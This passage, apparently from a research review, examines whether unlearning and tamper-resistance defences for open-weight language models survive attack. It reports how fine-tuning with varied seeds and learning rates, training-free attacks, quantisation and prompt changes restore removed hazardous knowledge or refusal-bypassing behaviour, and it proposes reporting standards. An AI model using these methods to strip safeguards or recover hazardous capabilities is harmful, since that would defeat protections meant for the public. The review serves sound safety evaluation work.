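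### What TAR's developers reported

The 2024 version of the study claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". It reported 28 attacks, some lasting up to 5,000 steps. In the final version, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) claimed resistance to hundreds of steps and reported up to 26 attacks per subject, with 500 steps as the default.

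The table gives their final results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as percentages. The post-attack WMDP scores are averages over all the attacks, and the MMLU scores leave out subjects related to the removed knowledge.

| Subject | Original WMDP | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | MMLU, original → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
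| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

The attacks restored most of what RMU had suppressed but much less of what TAR had. But TAR lowered MMLU accuracy by 10.6 points on average, compared with about one point for RMU.

An average is also a poor measure of security, because an attacker would use whichever attack works best. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left TAR's accuracy at 30% or lower, but six raised it to at least 52%, and the strongest raised it to 68%, almost the original score.

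Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against some learning rates that its training had not covered, and against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. It withstood some attacks that used new data, so its resistance extended beyond the particular texts used in training. They suggest developers could patch the remaining weaknesses by adding similar attacks to the training, but an attacker can then look for another that the training left out.

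### Representation noising and sharpness-aware unlearning

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) introduces RepNoise, a method designed to stop people from training a chatbot to answer harmful questions. It pushes the model's activations on harmful answers towards random noise at every layer, without simulating an attacker. If the activations carry no useful information about those answers, fine-tuning should have little to build on.

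After fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers, Llama-2-7B-Chat with the defence applied still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions. But the paper's appendix also describes an attack with a higher learning rate that defeated the defence and raised the harmfulness score to 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1. The results depended heavily on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. At the same learning rate, the defence survived three passes through the data with one seed but failed after a single pass with another.

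Sharpness-aware unlearning, which Chongyu Fan and others proposed in 2025, tries to make forgetting stable under small changes to the weights. In outline, it solves

$$\min_\theta\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta+\delta) + \alpha L_r(\theta)\right].$$

At each step, sharpness-aware unlearning looks for the small weight change δ that does most to undo the unlearning, then adjusts θ so that the model still forgets after that change. ρ limits the size of δ. Weight Dist Reg moves the weights far from the original, whereas sharpness-aware unlearning can leave them nearby but tries to keep the unlearned knowledge from returning anywhere in the surrounding region. Its weakness is that an attacker can train for long enough to leave that region.

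### Which claims failed when others tested them

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025, first circulated in December 2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues tested the TAR and RepNoise models that the developers had released. They used only fine-tuning attacks, which both defences were meant to withstand.

The test of RepNoise used the developers' own code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the training examples, so that each run of the attack was slightly different. The developers' original result fell within the range observed over five runs. But at two of the three learning rates, the worst run produced a model almost as harmful as the chatbot with no defence. The claim that the model would keep refusing after training on 10,000 examples therefore depended on the attacker trying only once.

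Qi and colleagues repeated three of the TAR developers' attacks for recovering hazardous biology knowledge, five times each. Changing the random seed was again enough to make the defence fail. These attacks lasted 1,000 steps, so the result contradicts the 2024 claim that TAR resists thousands of steps.

Other small changes weakened the claims of durability. Qi and colleagues got very different results when they used another implementation of the same training procedure, slightly altered the fine-tuning settings, or changed the prompt template around the test questions. The template result is a particular problem for unlearning because changing the template involves no extra training, so any additional correct answers must come from what the weights already encode. They also found side effects that the original evaluations had missed, which weakens the claim that the safeguards preserve general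 ability.

RepNoise was still unstable in more recent tests. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares it with BECON, a newer defence, using three random seeds. Under one attack, RepNoise's harmfulness scores were 9.6, 46.2 and 42.2, where lower is better, while BECON's were between 32.9 and 34.3. The averages were almost the same, but the first seed alone would have made RepNoise look far better.

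### Longer training and other kinds of attack

Qi and colleagues mostly varied details of the attack. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, trained for longer. They reviewed fifteen defences, including TAR, RepNoise and sharpness-aware unlearning, and found that each assumes a limited attacker. For example, TAR trains the model against a short simulated attack, and sharpness-aware unlearning is designed to withstand a small change in the weights. The developer must choose one of these limits before release, while the attacker chooses how long to train afterwards.

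They then tested six of the defences on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran the attack on each combination at three learning rates, which gave 72 runs, and each run made three passes over 9,000 harmful questions and answers. In all 72, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average increase was 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Any increase in harmfulness counts as "more harmful than at release", so that criterion is easy to meet. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are stronger evidence, because at the highest learning rate all six defended models ended within 0.013 of the undefended model in harmfulness. However, one defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low on Zephyr-7B throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability.

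TAR and RepNoise were not among the six. Sharpness-aware unlearning was included, but Zloczower and colleagues used it to suppress harmful answers rather than to remove WMDP knowledge, which it was designed to do. Their experiment is therefore good evidence about safeguards on a chatbot's behaviour but weaker evidence about the removal of hazardous knowledge.

An attacker may not need to fine-tune. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested two well-known attacks that involve no training against TAR and SEAM, a defence that tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. On one set of harmful requests, the stronger attack raised the success rate from 2% to 73% against SEAM and from 5% to 26% against TAR. Across the other sets of requests and models, success rates reached 96%.

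These figures count a request as successful if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked. That is realistic for an attacker who has the weights, but it overstates how often a single attempt succeeds. When Kuo and colleagues chose one variant in advance, it succeeded 58% of the time against SEAM but only 6% against TAR. TAR's resistance came at the expense of general capability, with an MMLU score of 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the original model.

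The experiment also used versions of TAR and SEAM that train a model to refuse. These versions don't try to remove the underlying knowledge, so it isn't surprising that an attack on refusal could reach it. Che and colleagues tested the version of TAR that unlearns biology, and it never rose above 36%, even when they changed its activations or deleted weights.

Kuo and colleagues also measured ordinary fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. TAR lowered the attacks' success rate from 76.6% to 50.4%, the best result among five defences, while RepNoise lowered it only to 75.8%. When they added a defence trained specifically against their own stronger attack, that attack's success rate fell from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning attacks worked as well as before.

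### Newer methods

Three methods from 2026 are designed to make unlearning last without TAR's large loss of general ability. All three change more carefully selected parts of the model.

**RepSelect** (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) extends CIR's idea of filtering common directions out of the weight updates. The paper simulated a fine-tuning attack on Llama-3.1-8B and found that the attack mostly changed the same few directions as standard unlearning methods. Harmless text also relies on these directions, so unlearning along them does unnecessary damage and is easy to reverse.

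RepSelect first trains a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set, to bring out the unwanted behaviour. It then computes the unlearning gradient and finds its 512 strongest directions. If v<sub>i</sub> is one of these directions and λ<sub>i</sub> its strength, the method replaces each vector a that goes into the gradient with

$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{512}\left(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)(a\cdot v_i)\,v_i.$$

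A direction ten times as strong as the weakest of the 512 keeps a tenth of its influence. The method makes one update with the filtered gradient and removes the adapter.

The researchers stopped unlearning once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had shifted by a small fixed amount. They then fine-tuned the model for ten passes over separate hazardous text and recorded the worst result. On WMDP biology, the average probability that Llama-3.1-8B assigned to each token of a correct answer rose from 0.017 before fine-tuning to 0.033 after it. For Qwen3.5-9B, it rose from 0.023 to 0.034. MMLU accuracy stayed within 1% to 2% of the original.

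Sondej and colleagues report that, after the attack, RepSelect's reduction in answer probability was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best older method. This ratio is less impressive than it sounds because, under such a tight limit on side effects, NPO and RMU had barely lowered the biology scores even before the attack.

Their experiment on harmful answers about animal abuse is more informative. The older methods initially unlearned about as much as RepSelect, but the attack completely reversed their unlearning. It also partly reversed RepSelect's, raising the probability of harmful answers from 0.128 to 0.178 on Llama-3.1-8B.

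The researchers also tried an attack designed around RepSelect's mechanism, and it recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning. They conclude that knowing how the defence works gives an attacker no advantage, but the attack probably did worse because its strategy was bad. The researchers had tuned every method, including RepSelect, to do well against the same fine-tuning attack they used to compare them.

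**Gradient sealing** is meant to block the gradients that fine-tuning learns from. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses gates inside the network whose output hardly changes when their input is very negative. The gradient through such a gate is then close to zero.

The method briefly fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on forbidden material and notes which gates' inputs rise. It then returns to the original weights and adds a penalty,

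$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seal}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\,u-\tau)^2\right],$$

which pushes the inputs of those gates below a negative threshold τ. Other parts of the loss suppress forbidden answers and protect general ability.

The hazardous-knowledge test used Zephyr-7B and 150 fine-tuning steps. Before the attack, the researchers adjusted each defended model to keep at least 95% of the original model's general performance. These are the WMDP accuracies, in percent, after 125 steps of the attack.

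| Defence | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 43.8 |
| RMU | 34.8 | 32.5 |
| RepNoise | 35.7 | 35.0 |
| Sharpness-aware NPO | 38.5 | 35.6 |
| Gradient sealing | 34.1 | 30.2 |

Gradient sealing came first in this test, but the attack was too weak to show that any of these defences is durable. It left RMU at 34.8%, whereas Łucki and colleagues restored an RMU version of Zephyr-7B to 62.4% with five examples.

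A second experiment tested whether the method could stop models from learning about 20 of TOFU's invented authors, who were new to them. After five passes of training without a defence, Qwen3.5-9B scored 90.9% on a measure of how much of the answers it could reproduce. With gradient sealing, it scored 45.1% when the attacker trained on exactly the questions that the defence had used, but 92.9% when the attacker used different questions about the same authors, so the defence no longer protected the model. The corresponding scores for sharpness-aware NPO were 48.1% and 93.0%. Gradient sealing did give some protection against new questions on several smaller models.

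The gates were also only partly closed. On a 2-billion-parameter model, sealing reduced the gates' average response to small input changes by about 24%, so much of the learning signal could still pass through.

**LOCUS** looks for the parts of the network that a capability depends on. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, pair each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swap activations between them. If a swap at some module changes how strongly the model favours the right answer, that module probably contributes to the capability. The method then finds the directions Q that distinguish hazardous from harmless questions, leaves out any overlap with directions needed for general tasks, and edits the module's weights:

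$$W' = W\left(I-\lambda QQ^{\top}\right).$$

With λ = 1, the module no longer responds to anything along those directions. The method then runs a short round of unlearning on about 1% of the weights in the selected modules.

On Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered average WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of general performance. Guessing gives 25%, so the model still had more than a third of its advantage over chance before any attack. Das and Roy then tried to restore the lost accuracy with up to 200 steps of LoRA fine-tuning. Accuracy rose substantially, though more slowly than with the older methods, and they describe the recovery as delayed rather than prevented.

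### Is resistance improving?

A defence can be useful without being unbreakable. Qi and colleagues compare it to a safe with a TL-15 rating, which certifies that it can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A model that resists 500 steps of fine-tuning might deserve a similar rating, and a later model that resists 5,000 would be a clear improvement.

The newer methods faced smaller attacks, so the published results don't show that kind of progress. The table estimates how many training examples each attack used, counting an example each time the model trained on it. The examples vary in length, so the comparison is rough.

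| Test | Examples |
|---|---|
| TAR, attacks repeated by Qi and colleagues | 32,000–64,000 |
| Six defences, Zloczower and colleagues | 27,000 |
| RepNoise, original evaluation | up to 10,000 |
| LOCUS | about 3,200 |
| RepSelect, biology | about 2,800 |
| Gradient sealing, WMDP | 2,400 |

Making unlearning resistant to fine-tuning does seem to reduce general capability less than it used to. TAR lowered MMLU scores by more than ten points, while RepSelect lowered them by one or two and held up well against an attack that completely reversed older methods on at least one task. TAR's resistance was also partly real, since it did better than the other defences in independent fine-tuning tests by Kuo and colleagues.

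Still, most of the evidence suggests that each defence mainly resists the attacks its developers tried. RepNoise failed when other researchers shuffled the data, and TAR failed when they changed the seed. On the largest Qwen model, gradient sealing protected against the questions used in its training but not against new ones about the same people. Any attacker might make these easy changes by accident, so the defences failed well within the attack budgets their developers had claimed they could withstand.

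It is too early to say whether RepSelect, like TAR, will turn out to be weaker than it first looked. Its developers ran all the attacks on it described here, and TAR also looked strong when only its developers had tested it. In a better test, an outside group would attack RepSelect with the larger budget used against TAR, try several seeds and learning rates, and report the best attack rather than the average. The group should also attack a model unlearned with RMU strongly enough to lower its score. If the attack can't restore the knowledge that model lost, its failure against RepSelect wouldn't show that RepSelect is better than RMU.

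## Which choices in a test change its verdict?

An outside group attacking RepSelect would have to choose how to word its questions, which numerical format to store the weights in, how to train the model and when to stop. Any one of these choices can determine whether the same unlearned model passes or fails.

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, ran into most of these problems in a single project at the AI company Reflection. They tried to remove a capability from a finished model so that fine-tuning would not restore it and neighbouring skills would stay intact. They used facts about geography and film directors, and the ability to write Perl, as harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. None of the methods they tried met all their requirements. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters and several results come from exploratory runs, so the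 study is better evidence of how tests mislead than of how often unlearning fails.

### The form of the question

Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse certain geography questions, and to name a wrong but plausible place if an attacker removed the refusal. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?"

The researchers then had a much weaker model, Qwen3-0.6B, propose several answers to each question, for instance Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa. They asked the refusing models whether each candidate was correct, and picked the one for which "Yes" was most probable relative to "No". When the list contained the true answer, this method found it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original Qwen3-8B.

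The 90.8% success rate excludes questions for which the weak model never proposed the right answer. Over all 159 facts the rate was 83.7%, slightly below the 85.2% that the weak model reached through a majority vote among its own proposals, so an attacker would have done better without the larger model. The refusing models could still recognise right answers, but the experiment didn't extract anything from them that a far smaller model lacked. Showing that such extraction is possible would require more obscure facts. Proud and Fram had also looked at some of the 159 facts while planning the experiment.

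The researchers found the same gap after RMU. They made 24 RMU versions of two Qwen3 models and tested whether each version still preferred the true place name as the end of a sentence. In the eight runs with the deepest edits, the score on this test fell to between 47% and 60%, but ranking the candidates by the probability of "Yes" still picked the true answer for every fact tested. All 24 edits also damaged other abilities more than the researchers allowed, so none would have counted as successful unlearning.

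A third experiment tested whether models could name film directors. After an attack that removed refusal, five defended models named the right director for at most 46% of the test items, while undefended models did so for 57% to 61%. When choosing among four names, the defended models were right 94% to 99% of the time. This contrast is hard to interpret because the two scores come from different questions and the researchers had accepted only attacks that kept the multiple-choice score above 90%.

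Multiple-choice scoring can also hide damage to a model. Fan and colleagues scored their twelve unlearning methods on WMDP both by the option the model picked and by whether its free-text answer implied the correct option. On one question, NPO and RMU both changed the model's choice from the right option to the same wrong one. In free text, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model wrote an incoherent sentence. Over the whole test, 70% of the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct's free-text answers implied the correct option, compared with 38% after ELM, 16% after RMU and 2% after NPO. Scoring with two other automatic judges gave much the same ordering.

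NPO also leaves the model unable to write some things it was not meant to forget, and without a check for this damage, NPO looks like the most thorough of the three. Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison between NPO and RMU on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that the model has to solve in writing. The figures are percentages.

| Test of Qwen2.5-14B | NPO | RMU |
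|---|---|---|
| WMDP, multiple choice | 36 | 32 |
| WMDP, free answers | 28 | 34 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 72 | 76 |
| GSM8K, written solutions | 0 | 90 |
| WMDP after fine-tuning on the forget set | 69 | 79 |
| WMDP after fine-tuning on GSM8K | 60 | 32 |

An evaluator who used only multiple-choice questions would rate the two methods about equal. Free answers about hazardous biology would favour NPO slightly, but the mathematics problems show that the NPO model could no longer solve even harmless problems in writing. A free-answer test therefore needs to cover the skills a model should keep as well as those it should lose.

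### When the unlearning stops

The step at which the developer stops training also affects the verdict, because a model can change a lot in a few steps. In one run, Proud and Fram applied RMU to all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B to remove its ability to write Perl, and graded the model's programs by running them. It succeeded in 94% of attempts at the start, 45.5% at step 367 and 11.4% at step 373. A developer who saved the weights every ten steps could release a model that was either mediocre at Perl or nearly useless at it, depending on which steps were saved.

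This is a single run on 33 problems, with four attempts at each. A model that no longer writes working programs may still contain a lot of knowledge about Perl. But eight runs with RepNoise were similar, and each lost much of the remaining skill in one step.

Monitoring a signal that takes less compute didn't solve the problem, because the same reading could mean that a model had lost most of the skill or little of it. The researchers tracked the average probability that the model gave to the tokens of correct programs. When this had fallen by a fixed amount, the RepNoise models had lost 76% to 93% of their Perl performance and the NPO models only 8% to 15%.

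Editing a single layer made the decline gradual. Proud and Fram counted a stopping point as clean if the model had lost at least half its Perl performance but no more than ten points in either Python or Bash, two related programming languages, and had not noticeably worsened on general text. All five single-layer runs had a clean stopping point, compared with at most two in five runs with three or more layers.

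They picked these stopping points afterwards from saved checkpoints, which a developer can do only by testing every checkpoint. When they stopped all-layer runs with a rule fixed in advance, three of five runs damaged the model's Bash ability before reaching the Perl target. Adding Bash examples to the retain set didn't prevent this in five further runs.

The clean single-layer edits then failed the relearning test. Fine-tuning on eight examples restored at least half of the lost Perl performance in all five models. Eight examples can't teach a programming language, so most of the skill must still have been in the weights. These five models would have ranked best in the study if the evaluation had checked only for removal and side effects.

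### Rounding the weights

Training programs often store weights in a 32-bit format, fp32, while developers usually release the finished model in a 16-bit format, bf16, which takes half the space and keeps only two or three significant digits. Saving the model in bf16 therefore rounds every weight, and a small enough change to a weight disappears.

Near 0.0123, neighbouring bf16 values are 2<sup>−14</sup> apart, or about 0.000061. Two such neighbours are 0.012329 and 0.012390. If unlearning adds 0.00002 to a weight of 0.012329, the result, 0.012349, is still closer to the old value, so saving it in bf16 restores the original weight exactly. If unlearning adds 0.00005, the result, 0.012379, rounds up to 0.012390, and the change survives. To survive rounding, a change to this weight must exceed half the gap, about 0.00003.

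For a weight w that already has an exact bf16 value, Proud and Fram give the general rule that an increase in its size vanishes if

$$|\Delta w| < 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w| \rfloor - 8}.$$

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The limit works out at 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight's size.

Saving a model in bf16 can erase much of the effect of an unlearning run that changes the weights only slightly. In early tests with gradient ascent and a variant of NPO, the probability of correct Perl programs had fallen 2.3 to 7.2 times as far in the fp32 model as in the saved bf16 copy. An evaluator who measures the model during training is therefore testing the fp32 weights, not the bf16 weights that people will download.

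Rounding can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Proud and Fram took a model that had unlearned Perl and fine-tuned it on eight examples with a learning rate of 0.000001. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. In fp32 the model regained some of its skill, but about 82% of that gain disappeared in the 16-bit version. This estimate is rough (95% interval 51% to 107%), and the test changed the model's arithmetic as well as its stored weights. At learning rates ten or more times as high, almost all the recovery survived wherever the attack had worked reliably. An attacker can raise the learning rate or keep the model in fp32, so rounding is no defence.

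Counting changed weights can't replace testing the model. In eight LoRA fine-tunes that removed refusals from a small Qwen model, saving in bf16 erased 37% to 41% of the intended weight changes, but the number of harmful requests the models complied with changed by at most eight out of 200.

### Coarser rounding and the text it restores

People who run open-weight models on cheap hardware often round the weights to 8 or even 4 bits each. This rounding, called quantisation, can accidentally undo unlearning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested it on MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter books. Among methods that also protected general performance, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have lost before 4-bit rounding and 83% after it.

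In one case, a model unlearned with NPO and a retain set scored 0.4 out of 100 for reciting the Harry Potter books, and 66.0 after 4-bit quantisation. A model that had never trained on those books scored 14.3 before quantisation and 13.6 after. Quantisation uses no training data, so this is unusually clear evidence that the text was still in the unlearned weights. Quantising to 8 bits changed little.

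The explanation resembles the bf16 one. If the largest weight in a group has size m, N-bit rounding uses steps of

$$\Delta = \frac{m}{2^{N-1}},$$

which makes the 4-bit steps 16 times as wide as the 8-bit ones. Unlearning methods use low learning rates to avoid damaging the model, so most weights move by much less than a 4-bit step. *QUAIL* (2026) describes the steps as buckets: if the original and unlearned weights fall into the same bucket, quantisation makes them identical. Unlike the released bf16 weights, the original weights here can lie anywhere in a bucket, so some small changes do get through. If they are evenly spread, a shift of a tenth of a step moves about one weight in ten into the next bucket.

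Zhang and colleagues suggested unlearning with a higher learning rate, but only in the parts of the network most involved in the forgotten text. In the NPO example, this kept recitation at zero after 4-bit rounding, but the score for knowledge the model should have retained fell from 57.0 to 46.1 even before rounding. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes unlearning with LoRA to concentrate the change into fewer, larger updates. *KUDA* (2026) introduces another unlearning method and reports that its effects mostly survive 4-bit rounding on MUSE and WMDP, with some loss of general ability.

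Rounding may also restore unlearned knowledge in fewer cases than the 2024 result suggested. Fan and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding raised an NPO model's score for knowledge of the Harry Potter books from 2.1 to 30.3, but left another NPO model's WMDP accuracy at 28%. In MUSE, the benchmark that uses the Harry Potter books, models learn the forget set through fine-tuning, so unlearning it may take only small updates that rounding erases. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly.

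Fan and colleagues' results also show that general damage to a model can look like better unlearning. With RMU, 4-bit rounding lowered knowledge of the forgotten books from 24.4 to 8.2, but it also lowered knowledge of the material the model should have kept, from 59.6 to 25.8.

### How the attacker trains

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, attacked the same unlearned models repeatedly, changing one setting at a time. They used Llama-3.2-1B and 20 of TOFU's invented authors. The table shows how much of the forgotten answers each model could reproduce, on a scale from 0 to 1, after one training pass over a mix of forget-set and retain-set examples. FRP, their own method, deletes weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

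| Learning rate | Never trained on these authors | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 0.000005 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| 0.00001 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 0.00002 | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| 0.00005 | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 |
| 0.0001 | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |

At the lowest learning rate, RMU looks like the most robust of the three methods. Doubling the rate makes it the least robust by a wide margin. At the highest rate all three look alike, because the attack has damaged the models so much that they can't reproduce anything well. An evaluator who tried only the lowest or highest rate would have passed RMU.

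FRP did best wherever the attack worked, but the comparison somewhat overstates its advantage. Its general performance before the attack was 0.405, against 0.581 for RMU, and a weaker model has less general ability to help it recover. When Chen and colleagues compared RMU and FRP models with similar general performance, the FRP models still recovered less.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, made just as much difference. At a learning rate of 0.0001, plain gradient descent left RMU at 0.035, while Adagrad brought it to 0.597. The length of the attack also mattered. After ten passes at a rate of 0.00001, RMU reached 0.999, NPO 0.820 and FRP 0.752. By then the model that had never seen the authors had reached 0.365, because the attack was also teaching the answers.

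The choice of fine-tuning data can reverse a comparison between unlearning methods. The RMU version of Qwen2.5-14B resisted relearning much better than the NPO version when fine-tuned on mathematics problems, but slightly worse when fine-tuned on the forget set. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, training on the forget set or the retain set alone restored little at a learning rate of 0.00001, while training on both restored many of RMU's lost answers. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), fifty steps of fine-tuning on background text failed to restore a secret that the researchers had edited out of a small test model, but a single step on the secret itself restored it. Because that step showed the model the answer, the recovery alone is weak evidence that the secret had survived the edit, although a probe could read the secret from the activations even before the attack.

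The random seed can also change the verdict, as Qi and colleagues showed when new seeds defeated TAR and RepNoise. Repeating a comparison over several seeds shows whether a difference is due to chance. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested an addition to an NPO-like method with three seeds. The addition lowered a measure of recovery with every seed, by 0.101 on average (standard deviation 0.032).

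### When the attack stops, and what a small rise means

Accuracy during relearning often rises and then falls as the model overfits its small training set. If the evaluator measures accuracy only at the end, a successful attack can look like a failure. Taking the highest score instead tends to overstate the attack's success, because the best of 100 noisy measurements will usually be too high. Xiao and colleagues train for up to 100 passes, average the accuracy over windows of ten passes, and report the best average. This reduces the effect of isolated spikes and still accounts for an attacker who stops training before accuracy falls.

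Even with a sensible stopping rule, a small rise in accuracy after a relearning attack may mean only that the unlearning was weak or that it broke the model. Ataee and Triantafillou ran such an attack on 11 checkpoints of Llama-3.1-8B produced by different WMDP unlearning methods. Accuracy on the forgotten material rose by 27 points for RMU and 30 for a variant of it. It rose little for models that had unlearned almost nothing and for models whose general behaviour had collapsed.

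### TamperBench and TamperTest

Two recent frameworks fix some of these choices to make results comparable. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, standardise the search for the strongest attack. They test safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, and leave unlearning for later work. Four of their nine attacks are full and LoRA fine-tuning, each on harmful and on harmless data. Another fine-tunes the model in other languages, and another alters the model's internal vectors as it runs. The other three use fine-tuning data modelled on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules.

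For each combination of model and attack, an automated search tries 40 sets of training settings. The framework then reports the highest harmfulness score, from 0 to 1, among the attacked models whose score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 10% of its original value. This limit excludes attacks that break the model. Without it, the search favoured a version of Qwen3-8B that complied with harmful requests but whose knowledge score had fallen from 59% to 18%.

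All 21 models, including five with added defences, had a worst-case score above 0.74. With both attacks tuned, full fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, so the choice between them seems to matter little against refusal training. TAR's developers, however, found it less reliable against methods like LoRA. These scores don't carry over to unlearning, since refusal training leaves the knowledge in place.

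Hossain and colleagues also show how much attack strength matters. They tuned a defence called Booster to protect Qwen3-8B against a weak attack that used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Booster lowered the harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of the two defences they tuned scored at least 0.82. Both results are correct, so a developer could honestly publish the low score from the weak attack.

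Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, measure hazardous knowledge and follow the model throughout the attack. They fine-tune every model for 500 steps on each of four datasets, always with the same learning rate, and test it every 100 steps. Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Their tamper resistance integral is the area under the product of the two,

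$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt,$$

where t is the training step and T the length of the attack. The published scores evidently divide this area by T, since they all lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose two models start with a product of 0.45 and end with 0.18, but one collapses at step 50 and the other at step 400. A test at the end would give them the same score. Their average products are about 0.21 and 0.40, so the integral is higher for the model that collapses later. But the integral doesn't show that an attacker willing to train for 500 steps would still break that model.

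Phi-3-Mini, a Microsoft model with no special defence, came first among 11 models with a score of 0.358. A model that knew little hazardous biology to begin with can score well on this measure, so it is a poor way to compare unlearning methods unless they start from the same model. Even then, some differences are too small to mean much, especially as each test had only 100 questions. A Llama 3 model defended with latent adversarial training scored 0.321 and the undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316, but halving the batch size changed Llama 3.1's score by 0.022. Dahlgren and Muhamed found the rankings stable across their four datasets, but they didn't vary the learning rate, and changing it reversed the ranking in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

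TAR came last, with a score of 0.145 in the ranking and 0.161 in the discussion. Its safety averaged 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer. Hossain and colleagues checked for this in their own tests of a TAR model, which scored 27 points below the undefended model on general knowledge. About eight of those points came from ignoring the required answer format and the rest from wrong answers. In their ranking, though, TAR had a slightly better worst-case score than the undefended model. The rankings differ partly because the first framework multiplies safety by the capability that remains, while Hossain and colleagues only limit how much further capability the attack may destroy.

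### What a report of a test must state

No framework can fix every choice in advance, since a new defence may call for a new attack. A reader can still interpret an unusual test if the report states:

- which saved weights the evaluator tested, in what numerical format, with what software and prompt template;
- the question format, the score that guessing would give, the number of questions, and any questions left out of the headline figure;
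- scores for the original model and for the unlearned model before and after the attack, with general ability measured each time, including on tasks that require written answers;
- the attack's training data and how it relates to the test questions, along with the optimiser, learning rate, number of steps, and whether the attacker used LoRA or full fine-tuning;
- every setting and seed tried, including those that failed, with the best result and the spread;
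- the stopping rule, and whether the evaluator chose the best checkpoint on the same questions that produced the final score.

The report should also include controls. If possible, the evaluator should run the same attack on a model that never trained on the forget set, to show how much the attack itself teaches the model. When an attack fails, the reader needs evidence that it could have succeeded. For example, Proud and Fram decided not to attack models edited with one method for locating knowledge in the weights, because the same attacks had recovered less than half of what ordinary RMU removed.

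PISCES is a method that edits the features of a model linked to a concept. PISCES models resisted recovery better than comparable RMU models. But when researchers applied the same kind of edit to randomly chosen features as a control, several of the resulting models resisted recovery too. The resistance may therefore have come from the way PISCES edits the weights and not from finding the right features.

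## Is knowledge kept out of training harder to restore than knowledge removed later?

The most informative control in relearning experiments is a model that never trained on the forget set. An unlearned model that regains the material with much less training than this control probably never lost it. *DETER* (2026), a study of defences applied during pretraining, uses this comparison to measure resistance. It divides the number of fine-tuning tokens a defended model needs to catch up by the number needed by a model trained on filtered data.

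An unlearned model can behave almost exactly like one that never saw the material and still relearn it much faster. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second one on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two made almost identical predictions in both languages. In a black-box test, the imitator would appear to have unlearned Korean perfectly. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the imitator learned it much faster than the English-only model.

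A third model started from random weights and learned to imitate the English-only model in the same way. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Both imitators had the same teacher, so the difference between them must come from their starting weights. The result was the same for models meant to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

A developer can also release the never-trained model itself, which makes data filtering a rival to unlearning as well as a yardstick for it.

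### Deep Ignorance

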